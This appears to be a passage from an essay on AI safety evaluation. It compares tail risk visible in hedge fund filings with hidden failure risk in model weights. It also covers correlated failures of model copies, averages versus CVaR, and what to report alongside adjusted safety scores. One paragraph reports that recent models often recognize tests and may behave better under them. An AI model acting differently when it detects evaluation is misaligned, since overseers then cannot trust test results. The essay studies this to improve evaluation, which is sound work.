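
An investor who sees a fund's positions can calculate what it would lose in a crash that has not happened. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2016), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, tested how much of a fund's tail risk can be seen in its disclosed holdings. They measured tail risk by how often a fund's worst months coincided with the stock market's, and by how large its losses were compared with the market's.

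Funds with the most tail risk earned 4.68% a year more than those with the least, after adjustment for seven standard risk factors. In October 2008, the riskiest funds did 16.8 percentage points worse than funds with no measured tail risk. High adjusted returns were therefore partly compensation for crash risk.

American rules require institutions that manage more than $100 million in listed securities to disclose their long positions every quarter. Among 793 hedge fund firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in the tail risk of the disclosed shares was associated with a 0.07 increase in the firm's own tail risk, which averaged 0.38. But the rules do not cover short positions, so the filings never show that a fund has sold put options. In a separate analysis of returns, a similar increase in how closely a fund resembled a put seller was associated with a 0.26 increase in tail risk. The filings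 therefore probably omitted the more important source of risk.

A model's weights give a tester more complete information than a hedge fund's filings give an investor, but they are harder to interpret. Filings can leave out short positions, and they go out of date. Hedge funds moved out of crash-prone shares in the months before October 2008, so filings from that March overstated their risk. Weights are complete and stay the same until the developer changes them. But an option contract states what the seller owes at every share price, while weights come with no such description of what the model will do. The tester has to work out what each part of the model does, and then how the parts combine in a situation that has never occurred.

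Current tools for looking inside models are poorly suited to finding hidden tail risk. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. The Alignment Research Center notes that these autoencoders learn from data that probably contain no catastrophes, so they may never learn the features that would matter in one.

Calculating a failure's probability from a network's internals has worked only for simple networks. Parulekar and Liu mention algorithms that can beat sampling, even for rare events, but only on untrained networks with random weights. Calculating risk from a model's internals, as one might from a fund's holdings, is therefore still more a goal for testers than something they can do now.

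### Copies and tests

Copying a model makes it easier to test, but the copies can also fail together. Suppose ten copies of B run at once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe failure with a harm of 10,000. Their combined average harm is 1.3 whether they fail independently or all together. With $\theta = 0.001$, the exponential average is about 1,990 if they fail independently and 88,500 if the same event makes all ten fail. A test that runs one copy at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Hedge funds can crash together too, but they have different managers and positions, whereas copies of a model share every weakness.

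A fund's returns come from the same market in which its investors have their money, but a model's test results come from tests rather than real use, and the training studies found signs that recent models often recognize when they are being tested. If a model behaves better because it has noticed the test, even a million clean runs provide little reassurance about real use. More runs make the estimate of its test behavior more precise but don't reduce the difference between test and use. Only evidence from real use, or from tests that the model cannot distinguish from it, addresses that difference.

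### The case for keeping averages

Averages are still worth using. An average over 1,000 prompts takes little compute, and its standard error is small enough to show whether a training change has made common failures noticeably more frequent. Common failures may also cause most of the harm. If B failed severely once in 10 million uses instead of once in 100,000, its severe failures would add only 0.001 to its average harm, and the safety score would rank A and B correctly.

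A tail measure has so far added little for common social harms. Abhishek and colleagues recommend excluding models whose CVaR is above a chosen limit instead of ranking all the models. In their results, a CVaR limit of 5 would exclude five of the 11 models, and a limit of 1 on average harm would exclude the same five. The two kinds of limit can disagree only about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also treat their harm scores as an ordering, not as calibrated amounts of harm, so an average of the worst scores is hard to interpret. They warn that a low score may mean the model avoided the task.

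The capability adjustment is also still useful for comparing training methods, but using the residual to decide whether a model is safe to release causes problems.

### What to report beside an adjusted score

A reader can judge a residual only with some further information:

- **The inputs to the adjustment.** The report should give the raw safety score, the capability score, the fitted line and the list of models in the panel. It should also give the model's dangerous capabilities without adjustment, since the regression can remove them from the score.
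- **The record of severe failures.** This means the number found, the number of independent trials and the resulting upper bound on the rate. Zero failures in 1,000 trials and zero in a million should not look the same.
- **The severity scale.** The report should define a severe failure, give the weights and explain who chose them.
- **The conditions of the test.** These include the source of the prompts, the number of answers to each, the tools the model could use and any signs that it recognized the test. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of 210 benchmarks test only single exchanges, which is a poor match for an agent that works for hours.
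- **The known gaps.** Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks stated their blind spots clearly.
- **The versions.** Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, system prompt, judge and scoring rules. The number of versions tested before the developer chose one belongs here too.

The report should also state how small a difference in severe failures would reverse the ranking. B's rate of mild failure is 1 percentage point lower than A's, which avoids 0.01 units of harm per use. If a severe failure does 10,000 units of harm, that advantage disappears once B's rate of severe failure exceeds A's by one in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts with no severe failures rules out only rates above 3,000 in a million.
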